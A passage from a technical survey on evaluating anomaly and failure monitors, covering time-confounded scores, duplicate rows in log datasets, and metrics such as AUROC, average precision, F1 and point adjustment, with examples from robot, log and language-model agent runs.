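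A single run can also be too small a unit to resample. When agents attempt each task several times, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues resample all of a model's attempts at a task together. For experiments with several interacting agents, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) resamples runs first and then agents within each run. Most of its tests had only one run per condition, so in those it could resample only agents. Intervals computed that way don't include how much the result would change if the whole group ran again.

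A single long log has no separate runs to resample. The stationary bootstrap, described in *Stationary Bootstrap* (2021), instead resamples stretches of consecutive steps, choosing the length of each stretch at random. The average stretch must be much longer than the span over which steps are correlated, or the confidence interval will again be too narrow.

### A high score on runs with no anomaly

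More data and a better split do not help when the score and the labels both rise with time. In the clearest demonstration, *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to play LunarLander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on nine kinds of anomaly, with 20 runs of each. Five kinds altered the recorded observations, for instance by adding noise or a delay, and the other four altered the game during play, for instance by making an engine command stick.

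Every run lasted 500 steps, and every anomaly began at step 166 and continued to the end. The usual AUROC compares the scores after step 166 with those before it. But the early part of a landing looks different from the late part even when nothing is wrong, so a detector that responds to this difference will score well. A rule that outputs the step number would score 1.000 on all nine anomalies without reading the stream.

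#### How to run the null test

The null test measures how much of a score comes from time alone. It needs only normal runs and the labels of the real test:

1. Set aside normal runs that the monitor did not train on.
2. Copy the anomaly labels onto them by step number. For LunarLander, this means labelling steps 166 to 499 as anomalous although nothing happened. If the onset varies in the real test, give each normal run the onset of a randomly chosen test run.
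3. Score these runs and compute the AUROC exactly as in the real test. Mittag and colleagues compute it for each run and average the results.
4. Resample whole runs to get a confidence interval.

A monitor whose scores do not drift should get an AUROC of about 0.5. A higher result means that the monitor's scores tend to rise during normal runs, which inflates its AUROC in the real test, and a lower result means that they tend to fall, which deflates it.

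One of the eight detectors measures Lyapunov divergence, which is how quickly a trajectory moves away from the most similar stored trajectory. It scored 0.812, with an interval from 0.761 to 0.865. Its average AUROC on the real anomalies was 0.901, which would have looked like a strong result.

*Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) uses a similar check on models that predict when patients will have a medical event. It gives each record a risk score based only on its date to see how high the metric can rise without any information about the patient's risk.

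#### Comparing the same time steps

Mittag and colleagues' main metric removes the advantage a monitor gains when its scores depend on time. For each anomalous run, they compare the scores from step 166 onwards with those from the same steps of a normal run with the same random seed. Both groups cover the same period, so using the step number alone as the score gives exactly 0.5.

| Detector | Null test | Same time steps |
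|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics model | 0.675 | 0.874 |
| Statistics of recent windows | 0.642 | 0.839 |
| Density of normal data | 0.376 | 0.730 |
| Disagreement among learned models | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder (reconstruction error) | 0.457 | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the normal mean | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.812 | 0.539 |
| CUSUM (accumulated deviations) | 0.637 | 0.495 |

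Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539, little better than chance. The learned dynamics model, a group of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. Only the dynamics model was detecting most of the anomalies, even though the two had first scored almost equally well. It also did best on four of the nine kinds of anomaly, including all three in which the game's dynamics changed. Simple statistics of recent windows, such as means and slopes, came close to it on average and did best on three other kinds.

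One could instead subtract the null score from the ordinary score and add 0.5. Mittag and colleagues also report this adjustment, but only as a diagnostic. Applied to the averages, it gives 0.589 for Lyapunov divergence and 0.760 for the dynamics model, well below the latter's 0.874. The adjustment lowers good detectors' scores too much because AUROC cannot exceed 1. A perfect detector with a null score of 0.675 would get only 0.825.

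These results come from one game and one trained agent. The same-step comparison also does not measure when a monitor raises an alert. The dynamics model took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to raise one, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data.

Matching is harder for language-model agents because the same random seed rarely reproduces a conversation with tools and customers. Evaluators can instead compare each anomalous step with the same step number in normal runs of the same task. This comparison matters most for monitors whose input grows during a run, such as one that embeds the whole transcript so far.

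### Runs that stop when the agent succeeds

Time can also inflate scores for whole runs. Many benchmarks stop a run when the agent succeeds but let a failing agent continue to the step limit. If an alert at any step flags the whole run, a monitor has more chances to flag failed runs simply because they last longer.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on robot policies by calibrating a clock, whose score is the number of steps so far, in the same way as each monitor. On a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the clock had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of successful runs left unflagged) of 0.971, while FIPER, a published failure monitor, reached 0.712. The researchers then recorded 816 new runs of another robot policy and changed only the stopping rule, which raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

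They also derive a limit that anyone can compute before building a monitor:

best balanced accuracy of a clock = ½(1 + D)

D is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successful runs that have ended and the share of failed runs that have ended. If 90% of successes but 10% of failures have ended by step 20, D is 0.8 and a clock can score up to 0.90. In 21 of 25 published sets of robot runs, the highest score a clock could reach was at least 0.76.

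To remove the effect, Li and colleagues compare only runs that are still going at a fixed step, so the clock always scores 0.5. At a quarter of the longest run's length, FIPER scored 0.533 on the block-pushing task, indistinguishable from chance, but it remained above chance on two of the other tasks. On a metric that penalises late alerts, the clock did not significantly beat FIPER on any task. The comparison changes the population, because quick successes have already finished, so researchers should report results at several steps.

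The same thing happens with language-model agents. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to state after each action how confident it was of finishing a household task in a text game. Each step's label is the final outcome of its run. Failed runs last longer, so late steps come mostly from failures, and a rule that ranks early steps as more likely to lead to success does well.

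| Steps compared | Stated confidence, AUROC | Step number alone, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| First three steps of each run | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| All steps, same task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Same task and same step number | 0.633 | 0.500 |

In the usual comparison, the agent's confidence scores lower than a step count. When the comparison is restricted to the same step of the same task, the step count is constant and cannot help, but the agent's confidence still scores 0.633, with an interval from 0.565 to 0.715. The ordinary AUROC therefore overstates the size of the confidence signal here, and it also obscures the fact that the confidence contains information a step count does not.

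### When time is real information

These corrections may discard useful information. A deployed monitor has access to a run's elapsed time, and Li and colleagues agree that this is legitimate information. In the robot tests of *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs 28, so an operator has good reason to worry when a run passes step 25. The recent past, which persistence depends on, is also legitimate information.

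Time should count toward a monitor's score only if the pattern will hold in use and the monitor will have the information when it must decide. Earlier steps of the same run are available by then, but later steps, which a random split places in the training data, are not. The fixed onset in LunarLander will not hold in use, because real faults do not always start at step 166. The longer duration of failed runs may meet both conditions, but only if the deployed agent has a similar stopping rule and step limit.

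When elapsed time is a valid signal, a time-out can use it without any training, so a trained monitor has to improve on the time-out. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for camera images in a test with 1,248 robot runs. Adding the images to a monitor that already had the robot's state and actions raised the AUROC by 0.0035. The gain was statistically distinguishable from zero but well below 0.02, the minimum they had set in advance as worthwhile.

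A signal may also legitimately grow stronger over time as evidence of trouble builds up. Testing for this requires following the same runs throughout, because otherwise the short ones drop out and change the comparison. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 coding runs that all reached at least ten turns. Their monitor's AUROC for comparing attempts at the same task rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Each figure compares runs at the same turn, so elapsed time cannot explain the increase.

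A monitor's usefulness also depends on the decision it supports. An operator can use a clock to justify a time-out, but not to choose which of two runs at the same step to stop. In simulations on one set of coding tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs after five turns would let an agent solve more tasks for the same number of tokens only if the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

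## Repeated rows in training and test data

The test data can contain exact copies of rows the monitor was trained on. A row is whatever the monitor scores, such as an event, a window of events or a whole run. Splitting the data by run or by time does not remove these copies, because agents repeat the same actions and can produce identical rows in runs weeks apart.

An agent waiting for a build to finish may make the same status call every 30 seconds and get the same answer each time. After a time-out, it retries the call that failed. A scheduled agent repeats the same routine every morning, and an agent that writes from a template sends hundreds of customers the same message with a different name.

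Two rows are exact duplicates when they agree in every field the monitor reads. Refund emails to two different customers are therefore duplicates if the monitor reads only tool names, but not if it also reads addresses. Near duplicates differ slightly, and finding them requires a similarity measure and a cut-off. A common measure for text is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. "Refund issued for order 4417" and "Refund issued for order 5120" share four of six words, so their similarity is 0.67.

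A repeated short sequence recurs inside rows that are otherwise new. For example, every refund run may begin with `find_order` and `read_notes`, even though no two runs match in full. A lookup table of pairs will match much of such a run, but a table of whole runs will not match it.

### Repetition on an agent forum

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for language-model agents, shows how much repetition a public agent stream can contain. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed the 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from its first three and a half days. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of the messages. Seven templates, including two adverts for a memecoin, accounted for 16.1%. There were also short loops, including one phrase that produced about 81,000 repeated word pairs.

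The forum had many near duplicates, although Holtz concludes that they are rare. Only 0.20% of sampled pairs of distinct messages had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5, but the forum had about 85,000 distinct messages, so at that rate the average message has about 170 near duplicates. These may belong to a few large families of similar texts, but a monitor that stored past messages would still receive many close copies of them.

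In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied a later, larger collection and found that four accounts had written 131,399 of its 405,707 comments (32.4%). Of their comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8% were posted on 5 February 2026. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds, and Li infers that one person ran all four with a script. Repetition on Moltbook also comes from the agents' ordinary routine, in which they typically wake every four hours or more, browse the forum, and decide whether to post.

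The 32.4% measures how concentrated the commenting was but doesn't directly measure how much of the text was identical. This concentration would still affect a test of a monitor. Under a random split, one operator would have written about a third of the comments in both the training and test data. A split at the end of 4 February would put nearly all of the flood in the test data.

Cleaning can halve the size of such a dataset. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a search for self-spreading messages in Moltbook posts up to mid-March. The researchers first removed every post that mentioned one heavily spammed token, which cut the dataset from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million.

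### How copies raise the AUROC

Suppose a test set has 1,000 normal rows, 900 of which are copies of training rows, and 100 anomalies that do not appear in the training data. A lookup baseline flags every row that is not in the training data, so it flags all 100 anomalies and the 100 new normal rows. Its recall is 100% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Its AUROC is (1 + 1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.95, by the formula for yes-or-no detectors used earlier for EdgeBank.

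Removing the test rows that also occur in the training data leaves 100 normal rows and 100 anomalies. The table flags all of them, so it cannot distinguish a new normal row from an anomaly, and its AUROC is (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

In both cases, though, the operator gets the same 200 alerts, half of which are real. The 0.95 also reflects the table raising no alert on the 900 copies, which has some value if the deployed agent repeats itself as often as the test data do.

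A learned model that memorises its training data benefits in the same way. Suppose a neural network assigns very low surprise to rows it trained on and random, higher scores to everything else. Each anomaly then outranks all 900 copies and, on average, half of the new normal rows, so the AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. More generally, if a share c of the normal test rows are copies that always score below the anomalies:

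AUROC = c + (1 − c) × AUROC on new rows

| AUROC on new rows | Overall AUROC when 90% of normal rows are copies |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

A model that is very good on new rows beats one with no skill on them by only 0.04. Repeated rows therefore make a poor model look good and hide how much better a good model is than a lookup table.

### Intrusion records and system logs

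The KDD Cup 1999 dataset, used in intrusion-detection research, consists of records of network connections. Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues (2009) found that about 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records were duplicates. According to Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, duplicates in the training set bias a classifier towards the frequent records, and duplicates in the test set favour detectors that happen to do well on those records. Both effects occur even if no record appears in both sets.

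The University of New Brunswick distributes NSL-KDD, a version without the duplicates. Removing them was easy to justify because the traffic was synthetic and its frequencies did not describe a real network.

System logs are a harder case because much of their repetition is real. In *Deep Learning or Classical Machine Learning?*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared simple classifiers with three deep ones on five public logs. One was from HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines, and four were from supercomputers. The paper also introduced LightAD, which tunes simple and deep models and picks the one that best balances accuracy and speed.

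A nearest-neighbour classifier had an F1 of 0.9970 on the log of the Thunderbird supercomputer, compared with 0.9345 for NeuralLog, the best of the deep models. It trained in 10 seconds, while NeuralLog took almost three hours.

Unlike the nearest-neighbour baseline described earlier, this classifier stores labelled anomalies as well as normal rows and gives each new log line the label of the closest stored row. Part of its lead also came from giving NeuralLog windows of ten lines, although the labels belong to single lines. When Yu and colleagues gave NeuralLog one line at a time, its F1 rose by 0.0401, which would shrink the gap to about 0.022.

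They then counted how many test rows also occurred in the training data. To see how well copying labels alone would work, they tried exact matching, which gives a test row the label of its identical training row, or a random label if there is none.

| Log | Test rows also in training | F1, exact matching | F1, nearest neighbour | F1, best deep model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | over 99.99% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
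| Spirit | 99.98% | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| HDFS | 99.96% | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Thunderbird | 99.46% | 0.873 | 0.997 | 0.935 |
| BGL | 55.09% | 0.222 | 0.980 | 0.964 |

On HDFS, exact matching beat every deep model. On BGL, from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer, it did badly because it had to guess on 426,475 lines and flagged about half of them. The nearest-neighbour classifier still scored 0.980 on BGL, so it was using similar lines as well as identical ones. Most of the copies remained even though Yu and colleagues had split the four supercomputer logs chronologically, with earlier lines for training and later lines for testing.

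For HDFS, they also ran a test without duplicates. They counted how often each type of event occurs in each session (the events that concern one block of data), which reduced about 575,000 sessions to 589 distinct rows. After tuning, the three simple classifiers each had an F1 of about 0.94, while the deep models had 0.80, 0.85 and 0.92.

These scores are hard to compare with those on the full data. Normal sessions repeat far more than anomalous ones, so removing duplicates raises the proportion of anomalies. Anomalies make up 2.9% of HDFS sessions, but 418 of the 666 distinct rows (63%) in another encoding of the same logs. Flagging every one of those rows would give an F1 of 0.77. Before tuning, two of Yu and colleagues' deep models had a recall of 1.0, a precision of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.80, so they may have been flagging almost everything.

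Yu and colleagues did not remove duplicates from the supercomputer logs because they thought a test without repeated messages would be too unlike real use. They tested only models trained on labelled anomalies, and all five logs date from 2009 or earlier.

### Which events occur, and in what order

Many deep log monitors learn the order of events, on the assumption that anomalies disturb it. In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024) examined six public datasets and concluded that most of the anomalies have little to do with order. They also found that high detection rates on these datasets do not require advanced techniques.

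The code for the review, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes results for several simple detectors on HDFS, each trained on about 1% of the normal sessions.

| What the detector checks | F1 |
|---|---|
| Event types never seen before | 0.527 |
| Session length | 0.539 |
| Pairs of consecutive events | 0.854 |
| Triples of consecutive events | 0.877 |
| Event counts, compared with stored sessions | 0.956 |

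Flagging sessions by length alone has 99% precision but catches only 37% of the anomalies. The best detector is a nearest-neighbour baseline that ignores event order. It flags a session if its event counts are not close enough to those of any stored session. A separate implementation, *count vector clustering*, also flags any session with an unseen event type. On HDFS, it missed 12 of 16,838 anomalies and raised 376 false alerts, for an F1 of 0.989.

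Wu, Li and Khomh (2024), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, tested the same idea with a Transformer whose inputs they could switch on and off. On the HDFS, BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird datasets, the model's performance depended mainly on which events occurred, and adding their order or timing made no significant difference.

On HDFS, the order of events adds little information because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the dataset's labels are based on event counts. Order may well matter more in agent streams. For example, an agent that verifies a customer's identity after issuing a refund produces the same event counts as one that verifies it first. Wu and colleagues call the four datasets simple and ask for new ones with other kinds of anomaly.

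### Tests that separate the copies

In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured how much detectors on HDFS and BGL depend on rows repeated across training and test data. When they split the rows at random, 99.95% of HDFS test sessions and 88.39% of BGL test windows had the same event counts as some training row. In a second test on HDFS, they kept all sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest.

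The table shows average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score roughly the base rate, which is 3% for HDFS and 10% for BGL under the random split.

| Method | HDFS, random | HDFS, copies kept together | BGL, random | BGL, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on event counts | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Random forest on event counts | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
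| XGBoost on event counts | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| LSTM on event order | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| XGBoost on word vectors | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

All five methods look excellent with random splits. When identical rows in HDFS were kept together in either the training or the test set, performance fell least for logistic regression, the simplest of the five. That ranking is uncertain because results varied widely across the five ways of dividing the groups, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for logistic regression and 0.21 for the LSTM.

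On BGL, logistic regression fell to 0.277, and the method that used the wording of the log messages did best. Of the anomalous test windows, 55.5% contained an event type that first appeared after the training period. Methods based on event codes gave every such event the same "unknown" code, while word vectors could relate many of the new messages to older ones with similar wording. In one of four other test periods, however, XGBoost did better on event counts (0.902) than on word vectors (0.838).

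In results from the code for Landauer and colleagues' review, a lookup table of event types had an F1 of 0.993 on single lines of BGL after training on only 1% of the normal lines. But that 1% was a random sample from the whole log, so it included normal event types from every period. A table built only from the early part of the log would probably have raised many more false alerts as new types of normal message appeared.

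The way data is split may affect monitors trained without labels differently from supervised ones. In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) tested four fast unsupervised detectors on seven logs, in 672 combinations of dataset, detector and preprocessing. Shuffling the data before splitting it inflated the scores of supervised models but not of the unsupervised detectors.

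Repetition can still affect unsupervised monitors. In a very repetitive log, earlier lines already include copies of most later ones, so shuffling adds few more. Nyyssölä and colleagues also found that removing anomalies from the training data can improve detection. Lookup illustrates a possible reason, since a table that has stored an anomaly will miss every later copy of it. The results varied so much between logs that the researchers do not recommend any one method for all of them.

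### Whether to remove duplicates

The main objection to removing duplicates is that it distorts real frequencies, which a monitor may need. *How to Configure Masked Event Anomaly Detection on Software Logs?* (2022) reports that training next-event predictors only on distinct sequences from BGL reduced the accuracy of an LSTM from 93.8% to 25.1%, and that of a model based on counts of short sequences from 93.5% to 22.3%. A convolutional network lost only about five percentage points, and on HDFS no model lost more than eight. These figures measure prediction, not detection, but a monitor that scores activity by how surprising it is needs realistic probabilities.

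Repetition can also be the anomaly. If an agent gets stuck and makes the same call 500 times, removing duplicates leaves one ordinary call.

Keeping every row has the opposite problem, because a few patterns can determine the score. In HDFS, 54% of the normal sessions have the same combination of event counts, and 56% of the anomalous sessions have one of three others. A detector that recognised only those three would catch more than half of the anomalous sessions but miss the other 415 anomalous patterns.

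It therefore makes sense to leave duplicates in the training data, unless they are artificial as in KDD Cup 1999, and to report test results in more than one way. Suppose the 900 copies in the lookup example come from 20 distinct rows, and all the remaining rows occur once. The 100 anomalies are the same in each case.

| What the evaluation counts | Normal rows | Normal rows flagged | False-positive rate | AUROC |
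|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every row | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.95 |
| Each distinct row once | 120 | 100 | 83% | 0.58 |
| Only rows absent from training | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0.50 |

The per-row result predicts the operator's workload if the deployed agents' activity is as repetitive as the test data. Counting distinct rows gives a legitimate monthly task the same weight as a status check that runs every 30 seconds, so it shows how many kinds of behaviour the monitor handles. The last line measures only how well the monitor generalises.

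An evaluator can compute the distinct-row figures without deleting duplicates by weighting each row by 1 divided by its number of copies. This also works for monitors that use the surrounding context and may score two identical events differently.

These figures depend on what counts as a copy. HDFS has 26,814 distinct sequences of events but only 666 distinct combinations of event counts, so the evaluator has to say which of the two was compared. Timestamps and random identifiers should be removed before the comparison, because they make every row look unique. Copies can also have conflicting labels. Nine of the 666 combinations occur in both normal and anomalous sessions, so no method that reads only counts can classify all of those sessions correctly.

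Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting the share of test patterns that already occur in the training data. It is better still to report this share separately for normal and anomalous rows, because a lookup baseline gains only from the difference between them. If the table stores every training row, its AUROC is:

AUROC = (1 + share of normal rows seen in training − share of anomalies seen in training) / 2

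In the lookup example, the shares are 90% and 0%, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. If 90% of the anomalies were also copies, the AUROC would be 0.5.

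## Metrics that compare a monitor fairly with a simple baseline

Even when no test row repeats a training row, whether a monitor beats its baseline can depend on the metric. Each metric measures something different, and a simple method can score well on one without being much use to an operator.

### AUROC

AUROC is also the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Four-fifths of that range lies above 20%, where few operators would run a monitor. A simple rule can raise its AUROC a lot by putting easy normal items at the bottom of the ranking, without improving the alerts at the top. In MAADBench, a rule based on action type would put such items at the bottom.

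Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore perform differently at the false-positive rates that matter. The figures below come from the SILENT-Bench study by Naagarajan and Streif and cover 165 customer-service runs by a language-model agent, 144 of which failed.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.857 | 0.493 | 0.625 | 0.785 |
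| Internal activations | 0.842 | 0.472 | 0.556 | 0.674 |
| Both, plus tool errors | 0.859 | 0.576 | 0.632 | 0.708 |

The combined monitor and the text embedding are almost level on AUROC. At a 5% false-positive rate the combined monitor catches 83 failures and the text embedding 71, but at 20% it catches 102 and the text embedding 113. (The AUROCs are higher than those given earlier for the same runs because here the trusted runs stayed in the reference that scored them.)

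AUROC is suitable for comparing results across datasets with different base rates and for early tests where nobody has chosen an operating point. Anjum (2026), in *Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection*, recommends it as the main metric for ranking detectors, with average precision reported alongside it.

### Average precision

Average precision is the mean of the precisions at each real anomaly, each measured from the highest score down to that anomaly. If the only three anomalies rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average is 0.6. The top of the list counts most, which suits people who will only read the top.

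The chance level of average precision is the base rate, so a score of 0.30 is good when 3% of runs are anomalous and poor when 25% are. In the main SILENT-Bench data, 596 of 660 runs failed, so a random ordering would score about 0.90. Average precision needs a test set with a realistic base rate, or weights that restore one.

A narrow rule can score well by catching one common and obvious kind of anomaly. For example, the session-length rule for the HDFS system logs has an average precision of about 0.4, compared with a chance level of 0.03, even though it misses 63% of the anomalies.

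### F1 at the best threshold

A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p, so:

F1 of flagging everything = 2p / (1 + p)

Flagging everything gives an F1 score of 0.57 at a base rate of 40% and 0.10 at 5%. Many papers report the best F1 score across all thresholds on the labelled test data. That score can't be lower than the score for flagging everything, because the lowest threshold flags everything.

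Anjum describes a test on microservice telemetry where the F1 floor was 0.582. Three of the eight detectors, all autoencoders, only matched that floor and had an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.22. Their F1 looked respectable even though they usually ranked normal periods as more suspicious than faults.

F1 can also rank a trivial baseline above a clearly more useful monitor. Of the 165 SILENT-Bench runs, 87% failed, so flagging every run gives an F1 of 0.93. The combined monitor scores only 0.77 at a 10% false-positive rate.

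F1 is a fair metric when the threshold comes from trusted runs or separate validation data, the test set has the base rate expected in use, and misses and false alerts matter about equally. A baseline should get its threshold the same way as the monitor.

### Point adjustment

Sensor anomalies often last for many time steps. Point adjustment, a convention that dates from 2018, counts every step of an anomaly as detected if at least one of them is flagged. The reasoning was that one alert during an incident is enough for an operator to act.

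Suppose 5% of steps are anomalous, in stretches of 100, and a monitor flags 5% of all steps at random. Without adjustment, its precision and recall are both 5%, so its F1 is 0.05. With adjustment, it misses a stretch only if it flags none of the 100 steps, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Out of 10,000 steps, it gets credit for about 497 of the 500 anomalous ones and raises 475 false alarms. Its precision is now 51%, its recall is 99.4%, and its F1 is 0.68.

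Choosing the threshold on the test data makes this worse. Flagging 2% of steps at random raises the adjusted F1 to 0.77. If the stretches last 1,000 steps, flagging 0.4% at random gives 0.95.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that this had happened across a whole literature. The paper compared random scores with seven deep models on data from two water testbeds (SWaT and WADI), two NASA spacecraft (MSL and SMAP) and a set of servers (SMD).

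| Dataset | Random, adjusted F1 | Best deep model, adjusted | Random, unadjusted F1 | Best deep model, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

With adjustment, random scores beat every deep model on four of the five datasets. The exception is SMD, where the anomalies are shorter, about 90 steps on average.

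For each dataset, the unadjusted random scores are almost exactly the score from flagging everything. On MSL, flagging everything scores 0.190 and the seven deep models scored between 0.190 and 0.217 without adjustment, so they had almost no skill despite adjusted scores above 0.9.

Kim and colleagues also proposed using the error of an untrained neural network, or the size of the input, as a harder baseline than chance. Without adjustment, GDN beat both on four datasets, while none of the other six models beat both on more than one.

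### What replaced point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed a repair called PA%K, which still credits a detector for the whole anomalous stretch, but only if it flags more than K% of it. With K at 20, the random monitor above would have to flag more than 20 steps in a 100-step stretch. It flags five on average, so its F1 returns to about 0.05.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score when one warning per incident is enough. This score combines recall counted by incident with precision counted by step. The random monitor then has a recall of 99.4% and a precision of 5%, so it scores 0.095, the same as a monitor that flags every step.

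Range-based precision and recall compare whole intervals, and can reward early overlap or penalise an alert that breaks into fragments. Their many settings make them hard to apply consistently. Volume-based metrics widen each labelled anomaly by a buffer, so that an alert slightly too early or late still gets some credit, and average the result over many buffer lengths and all thresholds. VUS-PR does this for the precision-recall curve and VUS-ROC for the ROC curve.

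*The Elephant in the Room*, by Liu and Paparrizos, introduced the TSB-AD benchmark, which has 1,070 series from 40 datasets and uses VUS-PR as its main metric. The benchmark has separate series for tuning and for the final evaluation. Recent papers on sensor data mostly follow TSB-AD, but point adjustment is still used. For example, *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) ranks methods by VUS-PR and lists point-adjusted F1 as an auxiliary metric.

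#### The debate in 2026

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the newer metrics by using them to score detectors with no skill, such as noise and random walks, on 250 series with one anomaly each. The table shows how often these no-skill detectors reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors.

| Metric | One random attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (credits alerts near an anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
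| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

A single random attempt rarely does well on any of these metrics. But when a series has one anomaly, AUROC depends on where one short stretch of scores happens to fall, so random results vary widely around 0.5 and the best of many attempts can look excellent. Random precision stays close to the base rate, here about 0.3%, so picking the best of many attempts raises it only slightly.

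Lyu picks the best-scoring attempt separately for each series. Researchers who report the best of several seeds usually pick one seed for the whole benchmark, so the inflation in practice is probably much smaller. Lyu's test is still a good reason to report how many seeds were tried, especially when a test set has only a few anomalies. Even with VUS-PR, the best of 41 random attempts reached the 90% mark on a quarter of the 52 mostly real series in the NAB collection.

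In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) checked 37 metrics against nine properties, such as rewarding earlier alarms and fewer redundant ones. No metric had all nine, so they designed two that do. Their analysis leaves out metrics computed directly from scores, such as VUS-PR. It also assumes that every alarm requires a separate investigation, which would not hold if the software grouped all alerts from one agent run into a single ticket.

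*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) also criticizes VUS on practical grounds. It objects that VUS applies the same buffer lengths to every anomaly, and reports that scoring 32 detectors on 870 series with it took 7 hours and 38 minutes. Precision-recall metrics, including VUS-PR, are better supported than the alternatives, but no single metric has become standard. *LEAP* (2026) warns against treating small leads on the TSB-AD leaderboard as definitive, since the published scores come from different implementations and test conditions.

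### Recall at a low false-positive rate

Operators choose a false-positive rate they can tolerate, so a natural metric is recall at that rate, the share of anomalies the monitor catches. The table applies the combined SILENT-Bench monitor's recall, 0.632 at a 10% false-positive rate and 0.576 at 5%, to 10,000 runs.

| Runs that fail | False-positive rate | Failures caught | False alerts | Precision |
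|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 316 of 500 | 950 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 10% | 63 of 100 | 990 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 5% | 288 of 500 | 475 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 5% | 58 of 100 | 495 | 0.10 |

When failures become five times rarer, a monitor raises about the same number of false alerts but has far fewer failures to find. If 1% of runs fail, a monitor with a recall of 0.6 would need a false-positive rate of about 0.6% for half its alerts to be real.

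The 21 successful runs in this dataset are too few to set that threshold. Even the 10% rate is a rough estimate, because it comes from two of the 21 runs scoring above the threshold. If new successful runs resemble the old ones, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. A target of 0.6% would require at least several hundred trusted runs.

This metric favours a narrow rule that catches one obvious kind of anomaly with almost no false alerts, such as a lookup table for forbidden tools. An operator may want exactly such a rule, but evaluators should then report recall separately for each kind of anomaly.

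Comparisons should also use the false-positive rate measured on the test runs, not the target rate. Step counts are whole numbers with many ties, so a threshold might flag 3% or 8% of normal runs but nothing in between. A baseline that flags 3% will look weak next to a monitor that flags 5%, for a reason unrelated to how well it separates normal from anomalous runs. Naagarajan and Streif report recall at fixed false-positive rates for the text and activation monitors but not for step count, so the monitors' lead over step count at low false-positive rates is unknown.

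### Detection delay

Delay is the time from the start of an anomaly to the first alert. A monitor that alerts at every step has no delay, so delays are comparable only at the same rate of false alerts. Averaging delay over only the detected anomalies can make a monitor that catches just the obvious cases look faster than one that also catches hard cases late.

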